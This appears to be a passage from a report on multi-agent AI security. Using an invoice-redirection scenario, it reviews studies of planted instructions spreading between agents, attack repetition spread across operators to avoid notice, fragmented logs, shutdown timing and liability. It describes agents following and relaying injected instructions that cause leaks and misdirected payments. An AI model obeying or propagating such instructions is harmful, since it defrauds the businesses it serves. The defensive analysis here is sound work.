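A planted instruction can also tell an agent to pass it on, as *Prompt Infection* (2024) demonstrated. Using different models doesn't necessarily stop this. In *Agent Smith* (2024), half the agents in a group used one image-reading model and half used another, and a planted image designed for both models reached almost every agent. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports instructions spreading through three handovers between agents built with different software.

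Some models pass on an attacker's instruction more readily than others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) compared groups of agents, each group using a single model, and found that the first handover succeeded in 78% to 100% of runs. After that, the instruction kept spreading in some groups and stopped in others. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the attacker's goal spread further than the complete instruction, because agents often kept the goal but reworded the part about passing it on. In a chain of agents from different companies, one agent that drops the instruction could protect all those after it. A group with a mix of models may be more likely to include such an agent, but the study did not test mixed groups.

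Two studies of mixed groups suggest that the effect depends on which models are combined, although both measured ordinary influence between agents rather than planted instructions. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had an agent classify a text and then reconsider after seeing another agent's opposing answer. Depending on the task, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 17% to 79% less easily swayed by other models than by a copy of itself, while Llama 3.3 70B was 13% to 27% more easily swayed by other models. In *Contagion Networks* (2026), an evaluator's preferences grew stronger as they spread through every mixed group. Among agents with the same model, the preferences faded along a chain but grew when all the agents could communicate with one another. The researchers repeated these tests only a few times.

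Splitting a task among agents can create a weakness even when the model and owner stay the same. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) tested an attack on one agent and on a group of agents doing the same task. With GPT-5.4, the attack caused a leak in 11% of runs with one agent and 69% of runs with several. The other three models were vulnerable in both setups. This is the closest experiment to the invoice comparison, but it changed the number of agents, not the number of companies.

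A better test would keep the models, tools and permissions the same and change only who controls the agents and logs. It would also need investigators at separate companies who had to ask one another for records, since much of the difference between single-vendor and cross-vendor systems appears only after an attack begins.

### Logs and shutdowns at the company boundary

When the supplier complains that it has not been paid, an investigator on a single platform can search one log for the account number and find every other dispute that involves it. When the task is split across four companies, the payment company can confirm where the money went but not where the account number came from. The accounting firm can show that it received the number from another agent. The hotel has the altered invoice but may first suspect one of its partners. Each company may also hesitate to share records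 that contain other clients' data or could be used against it in court.

Split logs can also hide repeated attempts. In a small test with A2A, *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found that one malicious prompt failed in all five trials when sent once, but succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times. One operator could notice 15 attempts across its agents, but if the attacker spread them over four companies, each might see only three or four and dismiss them.

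The time an attacker has left depends on more than how quickly someone notices:

time exposed = time to detect + time to notify the others + time for them to act

An operator that controls every agent can suspend the payment agent itself, without first notifying another company. If the hotel takes two hours to reach the right person at the payment company, the attacker has two more hours to redirect other payments. Short-lived login tokens make the hotel less dependent on its partners. If its agent's tokens last 15 minutes and the hotel stops renewing them, the agent loses access within 15 minutes, even if the payment company doesn't respond. Losing access doesn't stop a task the payment company has already accepted, and an instant bank transfer is hard to recover whether the agents belong to one operator or several.

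The companies can prepare for this in their contracts. They could agree to keep log entries for a fixed period and hand over the relevant ones within a day of an incident. They could also name a contact who can suspend an agent at any hour, and test the procedure before they need it.

### Who answers for the lost money

The supplier will probably still demand its €4,000, although the hotel may reply that the supplier let an attacker into its email account. The hotel will then want to know whether it can recover the loss from anyone else.

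*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a similar case, in which an agent follows a planted instruction and pays a refund to someone who isn't entitled to it. Under common-law agency rules, an agent's acts bind its principal if they fall within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Apparent authority is what the other side could reasonably believe the agent was allowed to do. If these rules apply to software, the hotel would struggle to disown a payment request that its agent sent in the usual way. US and Indian laws also recognize contracts formed electronically, so the hotel could not avoid an agreement merely because software had made it.

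Lawyers developed these rules for human agents, who owe their principals loyalty and can be sued. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews work by scholars who doubt that the rules fit AI agents, because it can be hard to identify the principal or the limits of the agent's authority. Some propose changing agency law to recognize computer programs as agents, or giving AI agents limited legal personhood. According to the review, this debate relies heavily on common law and leaves out other legal systems.

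According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), when one agent passes part of a task to an existing agent, the outcome depends on whether the delegation was authorized. Suppose the hotel hired the accounting firm, and the firm's agent chose the payment company on its own. The hotel could argue that it never approved that choice, while the firm could argue that settling a dispute includes arranging payment. On a single platform, the hotel has only one contract to interpret, although that contract may limit what the vendor has to pay.

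Product liability law may not determine who pays when a correctly authenticated request turns out to be false. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive, and US law has not settled whether such software is a product or a service. The four companies would therefore do better to agree in advance who pays. In the invoice case, the contract could require the payment company to confirm any new bank account by phone, using a number already on file, and make it responsible if it skips the call.

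### The case for one operator and the case for open standards

A single operator can usually contain this attack better, because it can trace the account number, pause every agent and change the rules without negotiating. It can also correct mistakes quickly, as ServiceNow did when it fixed the BodySnatcher flaw within a week of the report. Companies that use an open protocol update at their own pace, and some providers in Lane's survey still kept their Agent Cards at the old path. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), an explicit warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped harmful ideas from spreading. A single operator could add such a warning to all its agents at once, while four companies would each have to agree to it.

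But the same control lets one mistake affect every customer. BodySnatcher was so serious partly because ServiceNow had used the same secret for all of them. Customers also depend on the vendor to decide what counts as a flaw, and ServiceNow said the behavior behind the Now Assist attack was intended. A customer who disagrees can change the settings the vendor offers or move to another platform, which may be expensive once its agents and records are on the first one.

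Open standards give customers more choice. If the accounting firm's agent proves careless, the hotel can replace that firm and keep its other two partners. Open standards also let outsiders examine the rules. Lotfi and colleagues found context injection and identity loss from A2A's published specification alone, and anyone could read the maintainers' arguments about fixing context injection in the Python toolkit. Researchers can find flaws in closed platforms too, as Costello did twice at ServiceNow, but they have to work out the internal rules by experiment. Public review doesn't guarantee a quick fix, and attackers can also read about published flaws.

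Open standards reduce dependence on one platform vendor, but not necessarily on one model or cloud provider. If four companies run their agents on the same model, the same planted instruction may work on all of them, even though each company has its own contract and logs.

The hotel could use both arrangements for the same task. It could keep the payment agent and its suppliers' bank details on its own platform, and ask outside agents only for facts such as the number of boxes delivered. If the payment agent accepted account numbers only from the hotel's own records, a false reply could change the amount of a payment but not send it to a different account.
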